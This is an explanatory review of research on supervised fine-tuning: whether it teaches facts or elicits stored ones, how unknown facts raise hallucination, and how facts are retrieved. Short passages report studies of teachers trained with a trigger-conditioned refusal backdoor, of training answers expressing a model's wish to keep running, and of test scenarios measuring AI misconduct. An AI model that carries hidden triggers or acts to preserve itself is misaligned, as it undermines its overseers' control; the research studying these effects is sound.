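The same runs also show a clear case of elicitation. After training only on science answers, Qwen2.5 rose from 38.5% to about 55% on the MMLU-Pro subjects outside science, such as law and history, whichever of the three teachers it had. Answers about physics can't have taught it law, so it must have become better at using knowledge it already had, or at presenting an answer that the grader could find.

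### Can unrelated text carry a fact?

If science answers can carry an attitude, perhaps they can also carry facts that they never state. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) comes close to showing this. It describes giving a Qwen teacher a false identity in its prompt, excluding that identity's names from the training data, and training a Gemma student on the rest. For all five identities tried, the student came to rank the teacher's assumed identity first as its own. For example, a Gemma model trained on 100,000 examples from a Qwen model posing as GPT ranked GPT first.

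"I am GPT" is a factual claim, but the name had presumably appeared many times in Gemma's pre-training data, so the new training only had to make one of a few familiar names more likely. Learning a catalogue code or a drug dose that the student has never seen takes more information, and there is no obvious reason why unrelated text would supply it.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers on exam questions, then had them write lists of numbers or answers to general instructions. They found that students trained on this output did better on the exams. The best case was the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, on ARC-Challenge, a school science test. Number lists from the exam-trained teacher raised its score from 50.0% to 56.3%, while lists from an ordinary teacher lowered it to 47.4%.

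The paper calls what passed from teacher to student "benchmark-associated knowledge", but it may not be knowledge of science. The teacher had been trained on ARC's training questions, which are separate from the test questions, so the student may have picked up a better way of handling multiple choice. For GPQA, which has 198 very hard science questions, the teacher's training did include test questions. The student scored 1.5 points higher, or three questions, with number lists from this teacher than with lists from the ordinary one, and it started close to the 25% that guessing would give. The two Gemma students' scores barely changed on ARC-Challenge. It would take larger models and much larger gains to show that facts pass from teacher to student this way.

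Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger. Students fine-tuned on these teachers' ordinary output refused triggered requests at most 3% of the time. Similarly, the finance student in Yu and colleagues' study did not take on DeepSeek's censorship. The training prompts did not call for the behaviour in either case.

### A better teacher can make a student worse

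The students described so far kept or improved their general ability, but imitation can also damage it. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the programming of Qwen3-8B, a model that had already learned to reason at length before answering. They trained it on 80,000 programming-contest questions answered by GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that is good at code, but the student got worse.

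The researchers at first blamed poor teacher answers, easy prompts or leaked test questions. They then concluded that the main problem was wording, and built a method in which the two models take turns writing each answer. The student writes connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see", the teacher writes the parts that solve the problem, and small classifiers decide where each should stop. The student also writes the final answer. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen3-8B solved after each kind of training.

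| Who wrote the training answers | LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | OJBench (code) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.1 | 18.8 | 60.2 |
| Teacher alone | 41.3 | 8.7 | 55.8 |
| Student, after seeing the teacher's answer | 51.5 | 14.2 | 60.6 |
| Teacher and student by turns | 62.9 | 25.4 | 59.3 |

About 78% of the tokens in the last row's data came from the teacher. The student could evidently benefit from this teacher's approach to a problem, but the benefit didn't show when it trained on the teacher's answers. Wording alone doesn't easily explain the third row, because the student wrote those answers itself and still got worse. Perhaps it learned to reason as though it already had the answer.

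Some of the damage may also come from training too hard. Huang and colleagues trained for up to nine passes over the data, and *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2026) reports that a smaller learning rate, which changes the weights less at each step, avoids much, but not all, of the loss of general ability from SFT on specialised data.

### The same answers in different words

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, came closer to holding content fixed. GPT-4.1 wrote answers expressing either concern for animals or a wish to keep running. Then either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrote each answer to make its reasons more explicit, and the researchers trained one copy of the student on each version.

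Before training, the student scored about 73% on GPQA. It scored 67% to 69% after training on its own rewrites, and 57% to 60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the student's own family, lowered the score about as little as the student's own did. A weak teacher therefore does not explain the drop in score well. The score fell further when the student had assigned the wording a lower probability before training, although the teachers differ in other ways too.

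The content was not perfectly matched. GPT-4.1's rewrites also gave the student a stronger concern for animals and a stronger wish to keep running, so they may have been more forceful as well as less familiar in wording. The experiment shows that rewording matters, but not that style alone explains the ten-point difference.

A larger experiment trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 answers that Claude Opus wrote from a philosophical outlook meant to make a model less self-interested. This cut the rate of extreme misconduct in test scenarios from over 40% to about 2%, but it also cut the GPQA score from about 70% to 48%. When the researchers mixed in 2,956 answers that Qwen3-32B itself had written to everyday prompts, the GPQA score was 68.7% and the misconduct rate was 4%. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same prompts did not help, so the benefit came from the student's own way of writing and not from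 more varied training.

### Lost knowledge or lost access

When the model's score on science questions fell from 70% to 48%, most of the science must still have been in its weights, but the model was failing to use it. In an earlier run, de la Fuente and Conmy waited until the Claude training had finished before adding 2,956 replies to everyday requests, and that model scored 71.2%. Those replies can't have retaught the model graduate-level chemistry.

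Some of the failure came from not giving a final answer. In one run that adjusted all the model's weights, it scored 50.5% and gave a final answer to only about 71% of the questions, while the original model gave one to 98%. A longer response limit would not have helped. The trained model was right on about 71% of the questions it finished, but these were the easier ones and the original model did better on them, so accuracy fell too. That loss could come from worse reasoning as easily as from missing facts. With the smaller student, training on GPT-4.1's rewrites and training on the student's own led to clearly different scores on GPQA, but not on a 400-question sample of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

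These experiments don't show that SFT can't teach facts, because they make a teacher's manner much easier to learn than its facts. In the formula from the previous section, coverage is close to 1 for manner and often close to 0 for a particular fact.

The damage makes the earlier comparisons between teachers even harder to interpret, because a teacher's unfamiliar wording can lower a student's score by more than its facts raise it. Mixing in the student's own answers from the start would help to separate the two effects. Adding them afterwards is riskier, because in the Claude experiment it raised the science score again but also brought misconduct back to 41%. Those researchers were tracking an attitude, and it remains to be tested whether newly learned facts would be lost in the same way.

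## What happens when training answers contain facts the model lacks

A teacher will sometimes write training answers containing facts that the student model has not stored. Some researchers think these answers do harm even when the facts are true. An answer that states a stored fact trains the model to report what is in its weights, but one that states a missing fact trains it to make a definite statement without that information. After thousands of examples of the second kind, the model may make confident statements whether or not it has stored the relevant facts.

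### Two ways to lower the loss

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on two questions about the daily doses of invented drugs it has never seen, with the answers 15 mg for morvadine and 40 mg for quilopran. Before fine-tuning, the model names a dose 10% of the time when asked for one. Otherwise it asks another question or says that it doesn't know. When it does name a dose, it picks with equal probability from ten common ones, including 15 and 40 mg. Each right answer therefore starts with a probability of 0.01. The table shows how the loss on the two examples can fall.

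| What the model has learned | Probability of each right answer | Loss on both examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.01 | 9.2 |
| Always name a common dose | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Always name 15 or 40 mg | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Which drug has which dose | about 1 | about 0 |

The model can remove 85% of the loss without learning anything about either drug. It will also probably learn to guess before it learns the facts, because both examples push the weights towards naming a dose, but only one links morvadine with 15 mg. Learning the two facts later doesn't remove the habit of guessing. If a user asks about a third drug that wasn't in the model's training data, it will probably name a dose for that too.

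If the base model had already stored both doses, it could have brought the loss to zero by learning to state any dose it can recall, and no example would have trained it against answering "I don't know" about other drugs. When the model hasn't stored the doses, the examples do train it against that answer, because they give a dose it could not recall.

### Sorting facts by what the model already knew

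Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea, then still largely conjecture, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and short questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and sixteen answers sampled with some randomness. They then sorted the facts by the results.

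| Category | The base model's answers | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Only sampled answers sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
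| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the rest. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it could reproduce most of the Known answers but few of the Unknown ones. If training stopped there, leaving out the Unknown examples made almost no difference to test accuracy. After fifty passes, the model could reproduce every training answer, but the Unknown examples had clearly lowered its test accuracy.

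The damage was greatest when the training data contained only Unknown facts. That model answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the early stopping point and 55.8% after fifty passes. With a natural mix of facts, the corresponding figures were 98.0% and 95.5%. Across all the mixtures, accuracy on the whole test closely followed a linear rule:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

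Here |*D*| is the number of training examples, and the two *N*s count the Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. On a dataset split evenly between the two, learning all the Known examples raises accuracy by about 3.7 points, and learning all the Unknown ones lowers it by about 4.2. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from training. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at saying who founded an organisation.

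Gekhman and colleagues concluded that models acquire facts mostly in pre-training and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts more efficiently, but they thought it taught more than style. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts in the same format. Practice on half-remembered facts seems to have helped the model recall other such facts, a form of elicitation that depends on which facts are in the training data.

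Another model was trained with "I don't know" in place of the answers to Unknown questions. At the early stopping point, it answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the model trained on the original labels answered everything and got 43.0% right. Wrong answers therefore fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. Training on the relabelled examples had made the model decline some questions it could have answered.

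### Harm after a single pass

Few developers make fifty passes through their data, but Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found harm after only one. They tested five Llama models on questions about places and sorted the training facts into five groups by how often the base model could already complete them. Accuracy peaked at 240 examples whichever group they trained on.

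With facts that Llama-3-8B never got right, going from 240 to 1,920 training examples lowered its score by 8.9 points. The model's largest drop, nearly 14 points, was between training on 240 partly known facts, which it could complete between a quarter and half of the time, and training on 1,920 unknown ones. That drop therefore reflects the kind of fact as well as the amount of data. At 1,920 examples, partly known facts were again the most useful. The model scored 57.5% after training on them, compared with 53.9% for the best-known group and 45.5% for unknown facts.

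Ye and colleagues then undid part of the training by resetting the weights that fine-tuning had changed most to their original values. Resetting 20% of the weights undid more than 90% of the total change, yet it raised the score of the model trained on 1,920 unknown facts from 45.0% to 54.8%. Accuracy on the training questions rose too, so most of the change can't have been storing the new facts. The remaining changes still mattered, because resetting 60% of the weights brought every version of the model below 4%.

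### Guessing or forgetting?

A model that gets a familiar fact wrong after SFT may have picked up a habit of guessing, or the training may have damaged the stored fact. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They first reproduced the 2024 result by training a small Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know. The model learned about 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on other facts it had known well fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. When they left out the unknown facts, that accuracy ended at 96%.

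They then taught the model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, but the name-like places did more harm. With 10,000 invented places, accuracy on real ones fell by 10.3 points for the name-like kind and 2.1 for the identifiers. With a million, it fell by 39 points for the name-like kind and at most 4 for the identifiers. A general habit of guessing doesn't explain this difference, because it should have done equal harm in both cases.

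The explanation that Kaplan and colleagues propose is interference. They picture the model's memory as a table that links an internal representation of each place, *k*, with a representation of its answer, *u*. Learning a new fact with the answer *a* changes the score of any answer *y* for an old place by approximately

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

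where η is the learning rate, *ū* is the average of the answers that the model currently expects, and the angle brackets measure how far two representations overlap. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names in similar ways. The identifier hardly overlaps with Milan, so learning it does little harm. Names that mixed real pieces with random ones fell in between, at 3.8 and 7.2 points, in the order that their overlap with real cities predicted.

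This is good evidence that training on new facts can damage a model's knowledge of old ones, but it doesn't rule out that SFT teaches models to guess. The test counted only questions the model used to get right, and a habit of guessing should show mainly on questions it can't answer. The model could also have learned to guess only about places with names like Loc_fcfb46ee, which would not affect its answers about Milan.

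An experiment by Becker and colleagues is more directly relevant to guessing. They split the answers in an instruction dataset into separate claims and checked which ones the base model, Qwen3-4B, already knew. They then made three versions of the dataset, in which the model knew all, half or none of the factual claims in the answers. Each version had the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. After training the model on each version, they asked it for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

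| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| Half | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| None | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models had trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other training answers contained no claims it didn't know refused often. The other two wrote about nearly everybody, and most of what they wrote was unsupported. We would expect this result from the argument about guessing. The experiment used a single base model, and the training answers also differed somewhat in length, though that is unlikely to explain a gap of 200 refusals. Unknown facts probably cause both problems, by interfering with stored facts and by training the model to answer even when it doesn't know the answer.

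### Examples that never get learned

A developer who accepts these risks may still not get all the facts into the model. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned the training answers in ten datasets into multiple-choice questions and asked the fine-tuned model each one five times. On average, the model got 15.3% of its training examples wrong all five times, even though the loss had stopped falling. This test probably misses many failures, because a model guessing among four options would be right at least once in five attempts about three quarters of the time. But it may also count as failures some examples that the model had learned as free text and couldn't apply to multiple choice.

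Xue and colleagues identify five causes and tried a remedy for each. The table gives the range of gains across four models.

| Why the model fails to learn an example | Remedy | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the background knowledge | Continued pre-training on background documents, then SFT | 9.4 to 14.1 |
| The answer contradicts something the base model confidently gets wrong | The same | 1.6 to 2.8 |
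| Similar training examples contradict each other | Keep them in separate batches | 2.5 to 2.9 |
| Later examples overwrite earlier ones | Shuffle the data and repeat what the model is losing | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| It gets too little practice on rare or complex patterns | Add passes until accuracy stops improving | 1.8 to 1.9 |

The gains come from different tests and allow only a rough ranking of the causes, but missing background knowledge stands out. On MedQA's medical exam questions, the model had learned 65.3% of the examples after two passes and only 66.8% after ten. With continued pre-training before SFT, it learned 82.1%. The results in law, finance and technology were similar.

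This result supports the view that knowledge has to come from next-token training on documents, but the support may be weaker than it looks. The researchers gathered about twenty documents for each unfamiliar subject from sources such as Google and Wikidata. They avoided copying the content of the failed examples, but some of the documents may have stated the same facts, in which case continued pre-training taught the answers directly. Extra passes have also worked much better in other studies. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's model learned most of its unfamiliar catalogue codes, and Kaplan and colleagues' model learned nearly all of its new facts. The material may explain the difference, since a code is a single association and a medical exam question often depends on several facts.

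### Cutting answers down to what the model knows

A developer can remove unknown facts from the training answers if they cause trouble. Becker and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, which they call knowledge-aligned SFT. The most effective, Recall Rewrite, uses a stronger model to split each training answer into claims and write five questions about each claim. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims passed this test. The stronger model then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

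On the biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% with ordinary SFT to 56.2% with the method. But the model declined to write about 252 of the 500 people, compared with 4 before, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. For each person it did write about, the model made roughly ten supported claims, the same as before, while unsupported claims fell from about eighteen to eight. This comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the ordinary model had made things up about nearly all the people who were later declined.

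The drawbacks were clearer on a broader set of 500 subjects, including companies and places. The share of supported claims rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, but the model made fewer supported claims about each subject it described and sometimes refused to describe well-known ones. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them requests for creative writing. Average scores on coding, maths and other general tests fell by only 0.9 points.

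A simpler method, replacing the training answers with ones the base model writes itself, did not help. Only 34.0% of the claims in the biographies were supported, slightly less than with ordinary SFT. The base model's answers also contain invented claims, and training on them reinforces the same guessing, so they need to be checked before they are used.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection checked factual training examples against what an older version of the model could answer. When a response should draw on the model's own knowledge, the company often took the training answer from older versions of the model. For factual examples, an older version tried each question sixteen times at six levels of reasoning effort. Reflection used a refusal as the training answer only if the model never got the question right and mostly declined to answer. It used a correct answer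 only if the model never got the question wrong and mostly answered it. Reflection also removed conversations in which the model guessed about current events or other live data instead of admitting that it couldn't know.

Reinforcement learning then gave Beam 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right was above one half. Before this training, when Beam reasoned for longer about test questions it had declined after little reasoning, it answered 41% of them wrongly. After the training, it answered 12% wrongly. Reflection states that this stage teaches no new facts and only reduces the number of wrong answers.

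### Adding facts at a lower price

Developers who want a model to learn new facts can't leave those facts out of the training data. Kaplan and colleagues found a way to add them while keeping most of the model's old knowledge. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the answer format, and froze a copy of it. They then trained the model on known and unknown facts together, adding a loss term that grew as its token probabilities moved away from the copy's. Accuracy on other well-known facts fell by about 2 points, compared with 15 under ordinary SFT, and the model learned almost as many new facts.

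They also tried updating only the attention layers, the parts of the model that pass information between tokens. The model still learned to answer in the right format and kept 93% accuracy on well-known facts, but it learned only 1% of the new ones. This is close to what SFT does under the superficial alignment hypothesis. But when they updated all the weights, the model learned 95% of the same facts, so the result depended on deliberately restricting which weights could change.

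Training a model on new facts can also weaken its ability to follow instructions. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught new facts to three small assistants, using 9,600 questions and answers from either engineering documents or biomedical articles published after the models' release. Ordinary SFT raised SmolLM3-3B's accuracy on the biomedical test questions by 21 percentage points, but its score on following instructions fell from 71% to 9%. For example, when asked for an all-lowercase letter encouraging a friend to vote, it wrote a single sentence that included a capital letter.

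The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the models had started to give answers of about that length to everything. Their scores on MMLU, which didn't require them to write an answer, barely changed. As in the experiments on teachers' wording, most of the decline was in how the models answered.

The remedy, InstructReplay, has the original model answer 9,600 general instructions before training. While the model learns the new facts, an extra loss term keeps its token probabilities on those answers close to the original's. Averaged over three models and two fields, scores on five general tests fell 2.4 points, compared with 28.1 under ordinary SFT, and scores on the new facts rose 15.5 points, compared with 15.2. In a version that trained directly on the text of the answers, general scores fell 3.1 points when the answers were the model's own and 7.5 when they came with the instruction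 dataset.

These results suggest that SFT does more than select a format, since it taught models thousands of facts that they had never produced in testing. But it can also damage a model's existing knowledge, its habits of answering or both unless something holds the model close to its earlier behaviour, so developers can't treat it as a safe way to add facts. The remedies reduce this damage without making learning much faster, and so far they have worked on models of up to eight billion parameters with mostly short factual answers. Shi and colleagues made one pass through their data, with fewer than three questions on average for each group of facts. Before training, SmolLM3 could answer less than 30% of the biomedical questions. InstructReplay added 22 points, but the model still failed on at least 47% of questions about facts it had just practised.

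## Why a stored fact may not be retrievable

A model that fails a question about a fact from its training may still have that fact in its weights, in a form that the question doesn't retrieve. Whether the model counts as knowing the fact then depends on how one asks about it.

Even strong models could recall many more of the facts they store. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using their lenient standard for encoding a fact and their strict one for knowing it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third when they answered without reasoning first. Some facts counted as encoded may have been guessed, because the encoding test supplies about a hundred words of the original passage, though the researchers chose facts they considered hard to guess.

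Models had the most trouble recalling rare facts. For the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. For the most-visited fifth, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. When such models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Training that improved recall could therefore raise a model's score on factual questions by many points without storing any new facts.

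### One biography or five

Checking every form in which a fact appeared in a real model's pre-training data is difficult, so Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li made up their own data. For a 2023 paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, they created biographies of 100,000 imaginary people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They pre-trained a model with 124 million parameters on these biographies alone, until it could reproduce them almost perfectly.

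They then fine-tuned it on questions about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about the people in the test, so any right answer had to come from pre-training or a lucky guess. Every run used the same kind of fine-tuning, and only the pre-training text changed.

| How the pre-training text described each person | Correct answers about the other half (%) |
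|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7 |
| Five biographies in different words, sentences in the same order | 41 |
| One biography with its sentences in five different orders | 70 |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6 |

More than half of the 9.7% came from birth dates, which always directly followed the name. A larger network trained on the single biographies 1,350 times also failed, so a lack of capacity or training did not cause the failure.

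Allen-Zhu and Li froze the pre-trained network and trained simple classifiers to read each attribute from its internal state at several points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier for the employer did no better than guessing until the words just before the employer's name, where it was right 99.5% of the time. The network had apparently tied the employer to all the text before it, such as "born on 2 October 1996, studied communications at MIT, so works at Meta". A question that gives only the person's name lacks the text needed to retrieve the employer. With five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could read nearly all six attributes at the first point, before the text had mentioned any of them, because the network had tied the facts to the person's name.

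The last row of the table strongly supports the elicitation view. Fine-tuning supplied no facts about the people tested, yet the model answered almost every question about them. The first row shows the limit of that view, since the same fine-tuning brought out almost nothing when pre-training had stored the facts in an unusable form. A developer therefore can't assume that SFT will enable a model to recall everything it read in pre-training.

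Even with only one biography per person, full fine-tuning taught the model to answer nearly every question about the half of the people it practised on. Those facts were already in the weights in some sense, because the model could recite them. But practice on one person's employer didn't help with the next person's, so SFT must have built a separate link from name to employer for each person. One could call that either adding knowledge or making stored knowledge accessible, so the result doesn't clearly support either side.

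Two further runs suggest that a model's access to facts about a person can improve without any change to the text about that person. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into pre-training instead of saving them for fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. When they added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned on questions about the celebrities alone, accuracy on people without varied biographies rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from books and Wikipedia didn't have this effect. By analogy, a model might be able to answer questions about a drug described in only one leaflet if its training data described other drugs in many wordings.

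These networks were trained only on biographies, which makes total failure more likely than in a real model. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses the same kind of data, argues that small networks trained this way store and use facts much as large models do. It also agrees that varied wording is crucial.

### The reversal curse

Varied wording doesn't help with every kind of question. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. They wrote each fact in 30 ways, always with the description before the name. The model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name (who composed *Abyssal Melodies*), but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description (what Uriah Hawthorne was known for).

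The training loss explains much of this. The name comes after "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is", so training rewards the model for predicting the name from the work, but not the work from the name. In a companion set of facts with the name first, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one when prompted with the description, so it was not close to producing the right answer. A model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement that is in its prompt, so the failure is not one of logic.

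*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that asking about a fact in reverse is a fair test only if the original fact supports the reversed question. A drug that treats gout isn't the only answer to "What treats gout?", because other drugs treat it too. A catalogue code identifies one condition, so the reversed question is fair, but a model that has learned to give the code for ataxia may still be unable to name the condition from the code.

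Calderon and colleagues favour the view that a model has the reversed fact stored but can't always retrieve it. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse, but in multiple-choice tests reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. However, a multiple-choice question shows the model the name it would otherwise have to recall. If "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can recall where Oasis played its first gig and check whether that place matches the one in the question, which needs only the forward fact.

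Work on remedies for the reversal curse also suggests that the reversed fact is missing from the model. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reduced the problem by also training on text in reverse word order, with names kept intact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two other training methods that help. They found that a method works only if it makes the model predict the item that would otherwise come first, and that the model seems to store the two directions as separate entries. If so, these remedies add a second fact rather than making the first one retrievable in both directions.

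### Practice with forms of request

The biography experiments varied how each fact appeared in training. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, kept that fixed and varied the model's earlier training. They trained one copy of Pythia-410M, a small base model, on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries, written only as statements. They trained a second copy on the same capitals, written as statements and in four other forms, including a question and the line "Capital of A: B". They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, written only as statements. The table gives the percentage of the new capitals that each copy produced correctly.

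| Request | Earlier practice with statements only | Earlier practice with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| "X capital:" | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9 | 16.5 |

Testing the first copy with the list line in the third row would suggest that it had learned nothing, and four times as much training on the new facts left that score at zero. None of the last four requests appeared in training, but the two with large gains closely resemble a line that the second copy had practised. The second copy's advantage was therefore largely limited to similar requests and mostly did not extend to "X's capital is".

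The practice answers didn't have to be true. When Jang and colleagues paired every country in the first stage with another country's capital, the later score on the list line was still 63.9%, and when they used currencies instead of capitals, the score was 90.0%. False capitals for other countries can't have taught the model the new capitals, so this is strong, direct evidence that practice in answering can raise a factual score without supplying the facts.

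A model's hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer computes. In the first copy, which failed on the list line, they then replaced the hidden state at the last position before the answer with the one from the matching statement. Accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%. The opposite swap cut accuracy on statements from 99.7% to 2.3%. A state from a statement about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), so the swap was not supplying the answer. A random state of the same size had no effect.

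Ending the list line with "is" instead of a colon is simpler and works nearly as well, raising accuracy to 94.8%. The model had learned to produce the capital after "is", and the swap largely recreated that cue. More surprisingly, shifting the hidden state while the model trained on the ordinary statements raised its later score on "The capital of X:" from 2.4% to 94.3%, with no intervention at test time.

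The model was small, and its training mixed plain sentences with Wikipedia text, which is closer to continued pre-training than to SFT. Newer base models start with more practice; Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, scored 60.3% on the list line without the extra forms. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect from rewording questions in any of their 13 models, as long as the direction stayed the same. Those models learned the facts in pre-training, where a fact may appear in many wordings. A fact that a developer teaches in a single wording is probably harder to retrieve with a reworded question.

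### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

If SFT mainly improves access, it should leave the model's existing mechanisms for handling facts largely unchanged. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* by giving models pairs of statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied hidden states from the true statement into the false one, one position at a time, and recorded which copies made the model more inclined to judge the false statement true. In Llama-3.1-8B, the map of influential positions was almost the same before and after SFT, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements.

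Du and colleagues found that hidden states copied from the base model into the tuned model nearly always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and also develops new ones. This fits the elicitation view for simple facts that a base model can already judge. It is weak evidence about new facts, because SFT could write those into the same layers without changing the map of where facts are stored.

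In the more recent *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found that hidden states kept almost the same direction after SFT, while the finer features that a separate network extracted from them changed a good deal, especially in a late layer. These results provide almost no evidence about facts, because the four training tasks were logical inference, maths, refusals and tool use. The starting model had also already been through instruction tuning.

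### Telling storage from access

A higher closed-book score after SFT proves only that the model now answers more of the test questions correctly. Several tests can help show whether SFT stored the answers or improved access to answers the model already had.

One method is to hold some facts out of the fine-tuning data, as in the morvadine example. Suppose that accuracy rises from 20% to 70% on the facts a model practised, and from 20% to 35% on similar facts left out. The 15-point gain on the second group must reflect better access, format or guessing. The practised facts gained 35 points more, but this is good evidence of storage only if they were new to the model, as invented facts are. A gap can also appear when the model has already seen the facts. With the single biographies, the model did almost perfectly on the practised half and badly on the rest, although it had memorised text containing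 all the facts.

Reworded questions test whether the model has more than a memorised reply. They should include forms unlike those in the training data and, where valid, reversed questions. The base model should be asked the same questions. Otherwise, facts it could already produce under a different wording will be wrongly attributed to SFT. A model that passes may still be poor at using the fact in multi-step reasoning, which needs a separate test.

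Asking the base model the same question many times, as Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi did with their catalogue codes, can miss a stored fact even after a very large number of attempts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (*Inside-Out*, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models. They also trained a classifier to predict from a model's hidden states whether an answer was correct. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in any of its 1,000 attempts.

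That study defines knowledge by ranking, which is the idea behind a forced-choice test. For a question *q*, let Ω be the set of pairs made up of a right answer *a* and a plausible wrong answer *ã*, and let *S* be any score that the model can supply, such as the probability it gives to an answer. The degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

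Random scores would give about 0.5 on average. This test can detect facts that sampling misses because the model doesn't have to produce the answer. The wrong answers should be of the same kind as the right one and about as familiar. Otherwise, a model may prefer the right answer just because it is a well-known name.

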